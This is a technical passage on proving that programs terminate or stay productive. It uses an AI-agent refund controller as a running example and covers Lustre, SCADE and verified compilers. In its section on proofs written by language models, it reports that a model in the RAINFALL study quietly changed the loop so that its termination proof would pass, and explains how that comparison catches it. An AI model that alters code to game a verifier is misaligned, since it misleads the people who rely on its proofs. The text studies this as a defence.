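One of the bugs resembles the endless retry in `lookup`. A serial port driver read data until its buffer was full, getting each piece from another driver. If the other driver reported success but delivered no bytes, the amount left to read stayed the same and the loop could run forever. A programmer could easily miss this because the code did check for errors. The path Terminator produced as evidence was 2,531 steps long.

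A verdict from such a tool is only as reliable as the tool, unless a second program can check the proof. Verifiers for ordinary software had no common format for termination proofs until Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld (2026) proposed one in *Transition Invariants Revisited*. The format records the kind of relation between earlier and later states that Terminator's method uses, and the paper shows how to translate lexicographic measures into it. At the 2026 software verification competition, SV-COMP, eleven verifiers exported proofs in this format and four other programs checked them.

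### What to do when the proof fails

The shop starts sending replacements for faulty goods, and each replacement order records which order it replaces. The time limit for refunds runs from the first purchase, so the controller follows the links back:

```
original(o) =
    case o.replaces of
        none:     o
        order p:  original(p)
```

A verifier will rightly reject this function, because if a data-entry mistake made two orders replace each other, the controller would go back and forth between them forever.

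One remedy is for the shop to store in each order the complete list of orders it replaces. The controller can then go through the list by structural recursion, which needs no separate termination proof, but the shop has to change its database.

Another is to supply a measure. The shop numbers its orders in sequence, so a genuine replacement always has a higher number than the order it replaces. The programmer adds a test for this:

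```
        order p:  if p.number < o.number then original(p)
                  else cannot_decide
```

The order number is now a measure. In Lean the programmer declares it with `termination_by o.number`, and in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, with `decreases o.number`. The declaration would fail without the test, because the verifier has no information about how the shop numbers its orders. The test also ensures that a circular pair of orders leads to `cannot_decide`.

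If the programmer names a measure in this way, Lean tries only that one. Otherwise it tests each argument for structural recursion and then searches for a measure. When it can't show that the measure decreases, it prints the inequality it failed to prove. The error message in the Lean manual suggests proving the missing fact separately, naming a different measure, or writing the proof by hand. Lean is strict about termination because its functions can also serve as proofs. As *WybeCoder* (2026) explains, a function that never ended could pass for a proof of a false statement, which would make the logic inconsistent.

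Even a sensible measure may need supporting facts before a verifier accepts it. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) gives an example that a language model wrote in Dafny for a program exploring a grid. The measure was the number of cells in the grid minus the number of land cells visited. Dafny rejected it, reporting that the value might not decrease and might fall below zero. Dafny needed intermediate steps showing that each pass visits a new cell and that the count of visited cells never exceeds the size of the grid.

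### The step counter

When no measure is available, the programmer can add one to any function as an extra argument:

```
original(o, steps) =
    if steps = 0 then out_of_steps
    else case o.replaces of
        none:     o
        order p:  original(p, steps - 1)
```

This is a step counter, which programmers also call fuel. The function is now structurally recursive on `steps`, and a verifier accepts it whatever the orders contain. The limit of three attempts in `lookup` works in the same way. A run that would otherwise never end now returns `out_of_steps`, and the check for missing cases makes every caller handle that result. In the refund controller, the caller should convert it to `cannot_decide`.

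Unlike a timeout, a step counter gives the same result on slow and fast machines for the same data. But it doesn't prove that the original function ends. The programmer has to choose the limit, and the verifier can't check whether it is a good one. With a limit of 10, a customer whose faulty kettle the shop has replaced eleven times gets no decision, and the engineers can't tell from the result whether the chain was long or circular. With a limit of a billion billion, the function passes the check, but a circular pair still keeps the controller busy for years. The version that compares order numbers has neither problem, so a real measure is worth looking for first.

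### Proofs written by language models

Supplying a measure takes some skill, though less than other parts of verification. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) found that most developers had little trouble identifying or writing termination clauses, but that planning and completing proofs was a bigger problem. Language models can now do much of the work on both termination clauses and proofs.

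They are also good at predicting whether a program ends. In *CWM* (2025), two open models with reasoning switched on were right about 94% of the time on C programs translated into Python. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) used all 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, sampling ten answers per program and counting any disagreement as "unknown". The competition gives 2 points for correctly answering that a program ends and deducts 32 for wrongly answering that it does. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, since replaced by newer models, scored 3,520 and 3,448 points, behind only the competition's winner, a conventional tool called PROTON.

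A controller's author can't rely on a model's prediction that a program terminates, because it comes with no evidence to check. The models had to give evidence, a graph describing an endless run, only when they answered that a program could run forever. When GPT-5 gave this answer correctly, a checking program accepted its graph only 41.4% of the time. Scores also fell as programs grew longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads.

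Models do much better when they work with a verifier and can correct their mistakes. DafnyBench is a set of 782 Dafny programs stripped of the annotations that the verifier needs, which the model has to rewrite. In January, *DafnyPro* (2026) reported success rates above 85% with two Claude Sonnet models. By June, *AxDafny* (2026) had reached 725 programs, or 92.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count complete proofs, so they don't show how the models did on termination alone.

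Li and colleagues measured termination separately in October 2026. Their system, RAINFALL, gives the model a C program with four blanks around its loop. The model fills them with code that stores the old value of a measure, computes the new one, and asserts that the value has fallen and that the loop stops if the value drops below zero. A conventional verifier then tries to prove these assertions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, with at most six attempts in total.

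| System | Programs proved, out of 358 |
|---|---|
| RAINFALL with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 333 |
| LOOPY (language model, no feedback from the verifier) | 314 |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 |
| UAutomizer (conventional verifier) | 283 |

RAINFALL proved 302 programs at the first attempt and the other 31 after feedback. Together with PROTON, it proved 346. On a subset of 170 programs, the DeepSeek model proved 161 at about 1.5 cents per program, and GPT-5.5 proved 163. The programs are small. They are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which could inflate the score but couldn't make a false proof pass the verifier.

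However, a model can change the program and prove that the changed version ends. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model receives the loop that has no linear measure, changes `x = x - y` to `x = x - 1`, and offers `x` as the measure. Every assertion is true of the altered loop. RAINFALL catches this by comparing the returned program with the original before it runs the verifier. This comparison found three errors in the 170 programs. It also rejected 16 answers with incomplete code or assertions, some of which could have been satisfied by a loop that never ends. A shop that asks an agent to prove that a decision step in its refund controller ends should therefore take only the measure and the supporting facts from the agent's answer, add them to its own copy of the code, and run the verifier on that.

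## Proving that an endless loop keeps answering

A measure or a step counter lets a verifier prove that `decide` ends on every proposal. Neither helps with `run`, the outer loop, because the shop wants it to go on forever. The verifier instead has to prove that `run` is productive, meaning that the next answer always comes after finitely many steps.

The proof is easier to follow if `run` is a function on streams. A stream is an endless sequence, and `p :: rest` stands for the stream that starts with `p` and continues with the stream `rest`. Like Turner's operating system, the controller takes a stream of events and returns a stream of decisions:

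```
run(p :: rest, state) =
    d :: run(rest, update(state, p, d))
        where d = decide(p, state)
```

The `::` in the second line does what `emit` does. Computing the whole output would take forever, so the program computes one decision and postpones the inner call to `run` until the surrounding software requests the next decision.

Definitions of this kind are corecursive. A recursive function such as `total` takes a finite list apart and stops when the list is empty. A corecursive function builds an endless result piece by piece, so a verifier must check what each call produces instead of what it uses up.

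### The guardedness check

In 1994 Thierry Coquand proposed a simple test for corecursive definitions, and the proof languages Agda and Rocq (formerly Coq) both use versions of it. The test requires every corecursive call to be directly under an output. In `run`, the call comes right after `d ::`, so the loop can't call itself again without first producing a decision. *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages* (Danielsson, 2010) explains that Agda requires at least one output above the call and allows no ordinary function between the call and the start of the definition.

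The guardedness check covers only the loop. If `decide` ran forever, it would never return `d`, so the verifier must also prove `decide` and `update` total. Each decision then takes finitely many steps, and each pass through the loop emits one decision, so `run` is productive.

Danielsson shows why the rule excludes other functions with a definition that deserves to fail. The function `tail` removes the first element of a stream:

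```
bad = tail(0 :: bad)
```

The call to `bad` is nested under an output, but `tail` discards that output. This leaves `bad = bad`, which never produces an element.

### A harmless definition that the check rejects

Suppose the shop wants to number its decisions for a log, and a programmer defines the numbers like this:

```
refs = 1 :: add_one(refs)
```

`add_one` adds 1 to every element of a stream. The first number is 1, and each later number is the one before it plus 1. The definition is productive because each later number depends only on the one before it.

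The guardedness check rejects it anyway, because `add_one` comes between the output and the call. The checker examines only the text of the definition, so it can't distinguish `add_one` from `tail`. If `tail` replaced `add_one`, the second element would depend on itself.

Here the programmer can easily find a version that passes:

```
refs_from(n) = n :: refs_from(n + 1)
```

Other definitions are harder to rewrite, and Danielsson offers a method for them. The programmer defines a small language in which `add_one` is a piece of data, like `::`, instead of a function. The checker accepts `refs` written in this language because only data surrounds the recursive call. The programmer then writes an interpreter that turns programs in the language into real streams, and the interpreter must also pass the guardedness check. Danielsson used the method on the Fibonacci numbers and on a program that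 labels a tree level by level, and described it as manual and somewhat ad hoc. The method still keeps out bad definitions. A programmer can write `bad` in a language that has `tail` as data, but the interpreter must then produce a first element for `tail`, and there is nothing to make one from.

### A filter that may never answer

Agents often send a proposal again when the answer is slow. Suppose a programmer makes the controller skip the repeats:

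```
run(p :: rest, state) =
    if p.id is in state.answered then run(rest, state)
    else d :: run(rest, update(state, p, d))
        where d = decide(p, state)
```

The call after `then` has no output above it, so the guardedness check fails. A termination proof won't work either, because `rest` is as endless as the stream it came from and nothing gets smaller. Danielsson gives the general form of this function, a filter that keeps only the stream elements that pass a test, and Agda rejects it for the same reasons.

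This time the refusal is justified. Suppose the controller's answer gets lost on the way to the agent, and the agent keeps sending the same proposal. The controller reads each copy, discards it and reads the next. Each pass finishes quickly and nothing crashes, but the agent never gets an answer.

The repair is to emit a result for every event, including the ones that need no new decision:

```
    if p.id is in state.answered then repeat :: run(rest, state)
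```

Both calls are now under an output, so the checker accepts the loop. The check for missing cases then reports that `enforce` has no row for `repeat`. The programmer adds a row that makes no payment and resends the earlier answer to the agent. If the loop emitted the earlier decision again instead of `repeat`, a second `allow` could pay the refund twice.

When the loop produces one output per event, the hundredth output always belongs to the hundredth event. A separate program can therefore detect a missing output by comparing the number of events with the number of outputs.

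Productivity is less strict than this, and some controllers have good reasons to read several events before they answer. Peter Hancock and colleagues developed a type for such programs, called stream processors, which Danielsson describes. A stream processor has two instructions: `get` reads an event and `put` emits an output. The type allows endlessly many `put` instructions in a row but only finitely many `get` instructions before the next `put`. The proof of productivity combines guardedness with a measure, since every step either emits an output or reduces the number of reads left before the next output.

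A controller that collects ten proposals and then answers all ten fits this type, because the number of proposals left to read falls from ten to zero. A controller that collects proposals until an end-of-batch event arrives does not fit, because it may read any number of proposals before answering. The shop's earlier batching code had this fault.

### Sized types

The guardedness check rejects `refs` because it has no information about `add_one`. Sized types supply this information in the function's type. John Hughes, Lars Pareto and Amr Sabry proposed them in 1996 for programs that keep responding to their surroundings. `Stream i` is the type of streams from which a program can compute at least `i` elements:

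```
add_one :  Stream i        ->  Stream i
tail    :  Stream (i + 1)  ->  Stream i
1 ::    :  Stream i        ->  Stream (i + 1)
```

To check `refs`, the verifier assumes that `i` elements are available and tests whether the definition yields `i + 1`. `add_one` keeps the number at `i`, and `1 ::` raises it to `i + 1`, so the definition passes. Starting from no elements, the program can compute one, then two, and so on without end. If `tail` replaced `add_one`, it would lower the number to `i - 1`, and `1 ::` would only bring it back to `i`, so the verifier would reject the definition.

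Sized types also reject the controller that skips repeats. Its type would have to guarantee some number of decisions for a given number of proposals, but the controller makes no decisions if every proposal is a repeat.

This precision requires the programmer to write sizes into types. The verifier can rely on `add_one` in `refs` only because its type relates the size of the result to the size of the input, so an existing library without sizes needs new types before the verifier can rely on it.

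Worse, Agda's version of sized types is unsound. Agda has an infinite size, ∞, for complete streams, and its rules treat ∞ as smaller than itself. But the method depends on sizes having no infinite descending chain, and a programmer can prove inside Agda that they have none. The chain ∞ > ∞ > ∞ > ... contradicts this proof. Agda users have turned the contradiction into proofs of false statements, and once one false statement can be proved, so can every other, including that a silent loop is productive. Agda's safe mode excludes features with known problems of this kind, so it doesn't allow sized types. Danielsson had warned in 2010 that Agda was experimental and had no verified type checker, so readers should be somewhat skeptical of the word "total".

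### Guarded recursion and the "later" type

Guarded recursion replaces the sizes with a single marker, `later`. The idea goes back to a 2000 paper by Hiroshi Nakano. A value of type `later A` is a value of type `A` that becomes available one step from now. A stream consists of an element available now and a remainder of type `later Stream`.

A definition may refer to the value it is defining, but only as something that arrives later:

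```
fix : (later A -> A) -> A
```

An operation of this type takes a function and returns a finished value. The function must produce an `A` now from an `A` that it will have one step later. Without the marker, the function could return its input unchanged, so `x = x` would be an acceptable definition of anything, including a proof of a false statement.

`refs` passes because the number 1 is available now and applying `add_one` to a later stream gives another later stream, which is what must follow `::`. `bad` fails because `tail` returns a later stream where the definition needs one now.

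Basic guarded recursion also rejects some productive functions. It requires the nth output to depend only on the first n inputs, so it rejects a function that keeps every second element of a stream, because that function's second output is the third input. Extensions with several clocks remove this restriction but require more annotations.

A controller that answers each event as it arrives loses nothing here, because its decision can't depend on proposals it hasn't received. The controller that answers in batches of ten would have to emit "pending" for the first nine proposals in each batch, which is a reasonable reply to a waiting agent.

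Kim, Nam and Hur (2025) object in *Coco* that guarded recursion makes programmers handle the marker directly in their types. They add that such approaches, including sized types, generally change the type system's rules, which limits their practical use. A team that already writes its proofs in Rocq can't adopt new typing rules just for one loop.

### Counting outputs with Coco

Coco is a library for Rocq that does not change the language's rules. It assigns +1 to a function that adds an element to a stream, 0 to one that returns as many elements as it takes, and −1 to one that uses up an element. If the values in a definition add up to at least 1, each pass through it yields something new.

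For example, a shop that gives its decisions odd numbers could write

```
odds = 1 :: add_one(add_one(odds))        1 + 0 + 0 = 1
```

One output and two neutral functions make 1, so the definition is productive. The count can also offset a loss against a gain:

```
x = 0 :: 1 :: tail(x)                     1 + 1 - 1 = 1
```

This is the stream 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on. AmiCo, an earlier tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, accepts definitions like `odds` once it has registered `add_one` as harmless. According to Kim and colleagues, it rejects `x` because it records only whether a function produces at least as many elements as it reads, not how many fewer it produces.

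The same count applies to a controller whose programmer describes all its states and decisions as two streams that depend on each other:

```
states    = start :: update_all(events, decisions, states)
decisions = decide_all(events, states)
```

`decide_all` and `update_all` go through their streams in step and apply `decide` and `update` at each position, so both have the value 0. The values along the path from `states` through `decisions` and back to `states` add up to 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. If the programmer forgot `start ::`, the sum would be 0. The first state would then depend on the first decision, which depends on the first state, and the controller would never answer.

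However, simple addition does not always give the right result. Kim and colleagues compare two definitions that consist of the same parts, where `head` returns the first element of a stream:

```
a = head(a) :: 1 :: tail(a)
b = 0 :: head(b) :: tail(b)
```

If `head` counts as −1, both sums are 0. But the first element of `a` is defined only as itself, while `b` is a well-defined stream of zeros, so any rule based on the sum would accept both or reject both.

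Coco therefore replaces each number with a relation that records how much of a function's input determines a given amount of its output. It combines these relations the way the definition combines the functions. For `b`, the first n elements always depend on at most the first n − 1, so each element depends only on earlier ones and Coco's solver proves the definition sound automatically. For `a`, the first element depends on itself, so the proof fails.

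Kim and colleagues evaluate Coco on worked examples rather than a benchmark. The examples include the Fibonacci numbers, a function that takes elements from several streams in turn, and the level-by-level labelling of an infinite tree. Coco computes and proves the productivity of these automatically, but only after the user rewrites each definition by hand as a combination of Coco's building blocks. For a function that is itself corecursive, such as `add_one`, the user must also state the expected productivity before Coco can prove it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AmiCo needs much less of this preparatory code.

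Coco can handle a filter if the user proves that infinitely many elements of the input pass the test. For the controller that skips repeats, the user would have to prove that the agent will always eventually send a new proposal, and nobody can prove that about a language model. Emitting `repeat` instead takes one extra word of code and requires no assumption about the agent.

The guardedness check is enough for most controllers, because the outer loop is only a few lines long and a programmer can write it to produce an output before each recursive call. The finer methods are worth using when streams feed back into each other, as `states` and `decisions` do.

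### A safety proof that accepts silence

Productivity still needs to be proved even if another proof shows that the controller never lets an unchecked action through, because a controller that hangs also lets nothing through. A machine-checked model of governed agents shows how a safety proof can hold for a controller that hangs.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* represents programs as interaction trees. Each point in the tree is a final result, a silent internal step, or a visible event with a branch for every possible reply. The tree can be infinitely deep, so it can describe a program that never stops. For an agent that issues refunds, a visible event might be a request to refund an order, with branches for "paid" and "card expired".

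The model runs a series of checks before every action, including checks of trust and permission. If all pass, the action takes place and the system records it. If any fails, the program enters `spin`, an endless chain of silent steps.

The paper then defines a safety predicate, `gov_safe`, under which an action may occur only after a governance check. It proves that every program satisfies this predicate once the checks are in place. The denied branch is easy to prove safe because `spin` never performs an action. If the refund controller worked this way, the first denied refund would stop it permanently and every later customer would wait forever, but the safety theorem would still hold.

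McCann (2026) acknowledges this in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, a companion to that paper, and describes denial as trading liveness for safety. Liveness is the guarantee that something the user wants eventually happens. McCann also proves that `spin` never equals a returned value, so a denied program at least never gives a wrong answer.

The predicate is also weak because any governance check, whatever its result, permanently switches on the flag that permits actions. A program that requested one check, was refused and paid the refund anyway would therefore satisfy `gov_safe`. In the model, a separate construction prevents this by sending every refused action into `spin`. Someone who reads that a system is "proved safe" needs to know whether the proof is about the predicate or the construction.

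The software that the model describes doesn't hang. In its specification, a denied action returns a reason and ends the sequence of actions. *Mechanized Foundations* reports tests of the software against this specification on more than 70,000 random sequences, and the 188th input exposed a bug. A list of permissions lacked an entry, so the software refused to run a command that the specification allowed. `gov_safe` could not have revealed this bug, because a wrongful refusal performs no action and therefore counts as safe.

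Both papers claim that governance does not reduce expressive power. Governed programs can simulate any register machine, a simple model of computation that can compute whatever an ordinary computer can. McCann also proves that when every check passes, a governed program gives the same results as an ungoverned one, apart from the events that the checks add.

The claim concerns only the agent's program. The policies that check it combine permission tests with "and", "or" and "not", so they always return yes or no. The claim therefore doesn't show that a controller can be total and still express every rule. The equivalence also holds only for runs without a refusal. After a refusal, the governed program in the model computes nothing more, so an agent that was refused $500 could not try again with $50.

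A controller can avoid all this by returning `deny` as an ordinary result, as `decide` does. The model's safety predicate could also rule out `spin` by allowing only finitely many silent steps between visible events, just as a stream processor may read only finitely many events before it answers.

### When no event arrives, or the answer comes too late

Each pass through `run` starts by taking an event from the stream, and every method of proving productivity assumes that an event is available. If the controller that answers in batches of ten has received only seven proposals when the shop closes for the night, those seven customers wait until three more proposals arrive the next morning, even though the controller is productive.

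The shop can reduce this risk by having a timer add a `tick` event to the stream every minute and requiring the controller to answer whatever is waiting when a tick arrives. A customer's answer then no longer depends on other customers, though the proof assumes that the timer works. If the connection that delivers events fails, the ticks stop too, and only a monitor outside the controller can detect the failure.

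Productivity also sets no deadline. A controller with the hour-long fraud rule still passes the guardedness check, and the finer methods accept it too, because they count the elements of a stream without measuring the work needed to produce each one. In Coco, an output counts as +1 whether it takes a microsecond or a week. To guarantee an answer in time, the shop has to limit the work inside each cycle. Some control languages do this by banning unbounded loops there.

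## Synchronous languages, where each cycle is bounded by construction

A flight controller has to run for as long as the aircraft flies and respond to each sensor reading before the next one arrives. Synchronous languages, which date from the 1980s, suit programs like this. Two of the best known are Lustre and Esterel. SCADE, the industrial form of Lustre, runs fly-by-wire, braking and other systems in avionics, railways, nuclear plants and cars (Colaço, Mendler and colleagues, 2023).

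In these languages, time is a sequence of cycles. In each cycle the program reads all its inputs, computes, and writes all its outputs, and the programmer treats the computation as instantaneous. *Teaching Synchronous Dataflow Modelling with Learn-Heptagon* (2026) calls this the synchronous hypothesis. *The Synchronous Data Flow Programming Language LUSTRE* (Halbwachs, Caspi and colleagues, 1991) explains that in practice the program must finish reacting to one event before the next occurs. Engineers can check this only if they know how long the slowest cycle takes, so the languages exclude anything that would make a cycle's length unpredictable.

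### A daily limit in Lustre

Suppose the shop lets its controller pay out at most $250 a day, and sends any refund that would exceed this total to staff. In Lustre, the rule looks like this:

```
node daily_limit(amount: int; new_day: bool)
returns (allow: bool; total: int);
var before: int;
let
    before = if new_day then 0 else (0 -> pre(total));
    allow  = before + amount <= 250;
    total  = if allow then before + amount else before;
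tel
```

A node is Lustre's version of a function. Each name in it stands for a stream with one value per cycle, and each line is an equation that holds in every cycle, so the order of the lines doesn't matter. `pre(total)` is the value that `total` had in the previous cycle. The first cycle has no predecessor, so `0 ->` supplies a zero there. With one proposal per cycle, the node computes:

```
cycle       1     2     3     4     5
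amount     90   100    80    60    70
new_day    no    no    no    no   yes
before      0    90   190   190     0
allow     yes   yes    no   yes   yes
total      90   190   190   250    70
```

The $80 refund in cycle 3 would bring the total to $270, so it goes to staff. The $60 refund after it is still within the limit.

The earlier version of the controller called `run` again at the end of each cycle and passed it the new state. Here `pre` carries the state forward, and the compiler supplies the endless loop. The programmer writes only what happens within a cycle, so they can't write an outer loop that fails to respond.

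### The causality check

`total` depends on its own previous value, which the controller already has when a cycle begins. Now suppose a programmer tries to simplify the test:

```
allow = total <= 250;
total = if allow then before + amount else before;
```

`allow` now depends on the current value of `total`, which depends on the current value of `allow`. In cycle 3, if `allow` is true, `total` is 270 and `allow` must be false. If `allow` is false, `total` is 190 and `allow` must be true. The equations therefore have no solution in cycle 3, although they have one in cycle 4.

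The compiler finds such errors without trying any numbers. It draws an arrow from each variable to every variable whose current value it needs, leaving out anything under a `pre`, and rejects the program if the arrows form a circle. A variable can therefore depend on itself only through a one-cycle delay, which is a simple form of guardedness. In the correct program, `total` points to `allow` and `before`, `allow` points to `before`, and `before` points only to an input. When there is no circle, the program can always compute its variables in some order, here `before`, `allow`, `total`.

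Like other sound checks, this one rejects some harmless programs. Halbwachs and colleagues give this pair, where `c` and `z` come from elsewhere:

```
x = if c then y else z;
y = if c then z else x;
```

Whichever value `c` has, one variable copies `z` and the other copies that variable, so the program could always compute both. But each variable's definition refers to the other, and Lustre rejects the two definitions because no algorithm can recognise all such harmless cases.

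A programmer can also satisfy the check and get the rule wrong. Adding a delay to the faulty line breaks the circle:

```
allow = (0 -> pre(total)) <= 250;
```

The program compiles, but it now tests a total that excludes the current refund. In cycle 3 that total is $190, so the program allows the $80 refund, which brings the amount paid out to $270.

When a program has many nodes, the compiler needs to know which of a node's outputs depend on which of its inputs in the same cycle. SCADE records this in the node's type. *Scade 6*, by Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, compares two nodes that add up a signal over time. One returns the sum up to the previous cycle, and the other includes the current input. Only the first can break a circular dependency, because its output doesn't depend on the current input. Similarly, the shop can use the sum of earlier refunds to decide on the next one, but not a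 sum that already includes it.

SCADE also rejects some programs because it compiles each node into a separate function. *Clock-directed Modular Code Generation for Synchronous Data-flow Languages*, by Biernacki, Colaço and colleagues, gives the example of a node that returns its two inputs unchanged, with its first output connected to its second input. Both outputs are well defined, but a single function can't start until it has both inputs. The programmer must either add a delay or tell the compiler to copy the node's equations into the surrounding program.

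### The clock check

Some streams don't have a value in every cycle. In Lustre, `x when b` keeps only the values of `x` from cycles in which `b` is true. The clock of a stream is the sequence of cycles in which it has a value.

Halbwachs and colleagues show why mixing clocks is dangerous:

```
b = true -> not pre(b);
y = x + (x when b);
```

`b` alternates between true and false, so `x when b` consists of the odd-numbered values of `x`. If the program were allowed to pair the two streams in order, the 50th value of `y` would be the 50th value of `x` plus the 99th. The program would have to hold 50 values of `x` in cycle 99 and 1,000 in cycle 1,999. A controller that runs indefinitely would eventually run out of memory.

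The clock check therefore requires the inputs to an addition or any other ordinary operation to have the same clock. A programmer who wants to combine a slow stream with a fast one must specify what value to use in cycles when the slow one has none. Lustre's `current` operator repeats the slow stream's last value, so the program stores one value instead of a growing queue.

Deciding whether two conditions always agree is impossible in general, so the compiler substitutes definitions and compares the resulting text. It treats `y > z` and `z < y` as different clocks, although they are true in the same cycles.

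SCADE runs two more checks. Its type check ensures, among other things, that programs never read past the end of an array. Its initialisation check ensures that no output depends on the undefined value that `pre` has in the first cycle. If the programmer had left out `0 ->` from the daily limit, this check would have rejected the node. The compiler produces code only if all four checks succeed.

### From equations to straight-line code

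The compiler then turns the equations into ordinary instructions, using a method that Biernacki and colleagues describe in detail. For the daily limit, the method works as follows.

The compiler first gives each delay an equation of its own, so that the stored values are easy to identify:

```
last   = 0 -> pre(total)
before = if new_day then 0 else last
allow  = before + amount <= 250
total  = if allow then before + amount else before
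```

Next it sorts the equations so that each one comes after those it depends on. The update of a stored value goes last, because the other equations must read the old value before the program overwrites it. Finally, the compiler writes two functions, one to set the stored values at the start and one to run a cycle:

```
reset():
    last = 0

step(amount, new_day):
    before = if new_day then 0 else last
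    allow  = before + amount <= 250
    total  = if allow then before + amount else before
    last   = total
    return allow, total
```

The finished program calls `reset` once and then repeats three actions forever: read the inputs, call `step`, write the outputs.

`step` has no loop, so each of its instructions runs at most once per cycle. If the node uses other nodes, `step` calls their step functions. A Lustre node cannot call itself, directly or through other nodes, so these calls form a finite tree determined at compile time. The work in a cycle therefore has a fixed upper limit, and engineers can convert that limit into a maximum time for a particular processor.

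Memory is fixed for similar reasons. Each delay needs one stored value, and each use of another node needs storage for that node's delays. The daily limit stores one integer between cycles, no matter how many refunds the shop has paid.

SCADE 6, released in 2008, added arrays, and its compiler generates loops to go through them. The length of every array is known at compile time, so the number of repetitions is too. For example, if a refund request could hold up to 20 items, the controller would have room for 20 even if the customer returned fewer.

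These guarantees have one large exception. Lustre and SCADE programs can call functions written in other languages, and Colaço and colleagues promise bounded memory only if those functions also use bounded memory. A programmer who imported the original `lookup`, with its endless retry, would bring back the fault the language was meant to exclude.

SCADE's compiler has about 50,000 lines of code. Because it meets the certification standards for safety-critical software, manufacturers don't have to verify separately that the generated code matches the model. Colaço and colleagues reported that about a hundred avionics systems at level A, the most demanding safety level, had used SCADE and its compiler.

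### Esterel's loops

Esterel programs look more like ordinary code, with instructions that follow one another, and programmers can write loops. Most instructions take no time, so many can run in a single cycle. `pause` ends the work for the current cycle, and the program continues from there in the next one. A simple controller could be:

```
loop
    present PROPOSAL then emit DECISION end;
    pause
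end
```

Without `pause`, the loop would reach its end in the cycle it started in, find the same proposal still present, and start again, so the cycle would never finish. The causality check alone doesn't exclude such programs, so Esterel compilers also run a loop check, which requires every path through the loop body to include a pause. Tardieu and de Simone (2003), in *Instantaneous Termination in Pure Esterel*, studied how to detect code that can finish in the cycle it starts in.

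The basic check works upwards from single instructions. `emit` can finish at once, but `pause` can't. Two instructions in a row can finish at once only if both can, and a conditional can if either branch can. In the loop above, the conditional can finish at once but `pause` can't, so the body can't either, and the compiler accepts the loop.

A check that only follows these rules can reject a loop that always pauses. Suppose the loop body pauses if `URGENT` is present, and then pauses if `URGENT` is absent. At least one pause always happens, but the check rejects the loop because each conditional has a branch without a pause.

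The loop check only ensures that each repetition takes at least one cycle, so it doesn't need a measure to prove that the loop ends. Because every repetition includes a pause, the code between two pauses runs without repeating, and early Esterel compilers turned programs into a finite set of states connected by loop-free code. SCADE 6's state machines come from this tradition and make at most one transition per cycle, so a machine can't change state indefinitely within a cycle.

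### A compiler with a proof

All these guarantees apply to the source program, and a faulty compiler could produce code that lacks them. The certification of SCADE's compiler is based on detailed specifications and independent testing. The Vélus project instead wrote a Lustre compiler in Rocq and proved it correct.

*A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre*, by Bourke, Brun and colleagues, connects its proof to that of CompCert, an existing verified compiler for C. The combined theorem covers assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions, for PowerPC, ARM and x86. It applies when the compiler accepts the program, the inputs have the declared types, and the program's equations give an output stream for those inputs. The assembly code then runs forever, alternately reading inputs and writing outputs, and the outputs are exactly those that the equations give.

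For the refund controller, this would amount to a proof of productivity for the code the processor runs. It doesn't cover speed, which engineers estimate with a separate tool. The memory bound follows from how the compiler works. Bourke, Pesin and Pouzet explain in *Verified Compilation of Synchronous Dataflow with State Machines* that it allocates all stored values in advance and uses neither recursion nor a heap, the part of memory from which programs request space as they run. They also extended the proof to state machines like SCADE's.

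Some of the compiler is written outside Rocq. For example, an ordinary program chooses the order of the equations and a verified check then confirms that the order is valid, so a mistake in the order can make compilation fail but can't produce wrong code. The theorem still assumes that Rocq's proof checker is correct, that CompCert's description of the processor matches the real one, and that the tools for turning assembly code into a running program work properly. According to the Vélus documentation, an optional entry point for simulating programs is also unverified, so testing a controller that way runs some code outside the proof.

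The theorem assumes that the equations give an output, so it doesn't cover runs in which certain errors occur. Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet showed in *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* that type and dependency checks rule out all such errors except those from arithmetic and logical operations. The shop's fraud rule could still divide by zero, and the theorem wouldn't apply to that run.

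Vélus would also faithfully compile the version of the daily limit with the misplaced delay. To catch that mistake, the shop has to state what it wants, which it can do in Lustre itself:

```
ok = total <= 250;
```

The shop needs a proof that `ok` is true in every cycle. The proof for the correct node is short. If the controller allows a refund, the new total has just passed the test. Otherwise the total stays at `before`, which is either 0 or the previous total. The faulty node fails in cycle 3. *Verifying Synchronous Dataflow Programs with SMTCoq* (2026) describes tools that automate such proofs for Vélus programs, using a solver whose answers Rocq checks.

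Halbwachs and colleagues focused on safety properties like this one. They argued that the relevant question for a railway is whether a train ever passes a red light, not whether it eventually stops.

A node can have a fault even when its property has been proved. If 32-bit integers wrap round on overflow, adding a proposed refund of $2,147,483,647 to an earlier $90 gives a large negative number, so the node would allow the refund and `ok` would still be true. Writing the test as `amount <= 250 - before` avoids this, provided that amounts are never negative.

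### Stream languages for monitors

Related languages, such as NASA's Copilot, describe monitors that report when another system breaks a rule. Copilot's design came from Lustre and from Lola, an early stream language for monitoring. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Copilot's developers verify the generated code against the monitor's specification. They considered adapting Vélus but judged that it would take considerable resources, partly because Vélus has extra machinery for Lustre features that Copilot lacks. Verifying each generated program gives its user similar assurance without a proof of the whole compiler, but someone has to rerun the verification whenever the rules change.

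RTLola extends Lola with real time, and *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) reports that engineers have applied it to crewed and unmanned aircraft. Its rules can refer to values from several steps back, so the memory they need is less obvious than for the daily limit. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains how RTLola calculates that memory. The tool builds a graph of which streams read which others, then finds the oldest value in each stream that any rule refers to. If a refund rule compares each amount with the one five refunds earlier, the monitor has to keep five past amounts.

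Rules about a period of time need a different method, because any number of refunds might have arrived in the last 24 hours. RTLola divides the period into panes and keeps one summary for each. If the monitor updates a 24-hour total every hour, it can keep 24 hourly subtotals and drop the oldest each time, so its memory use doesn't depend on the number of refunds.

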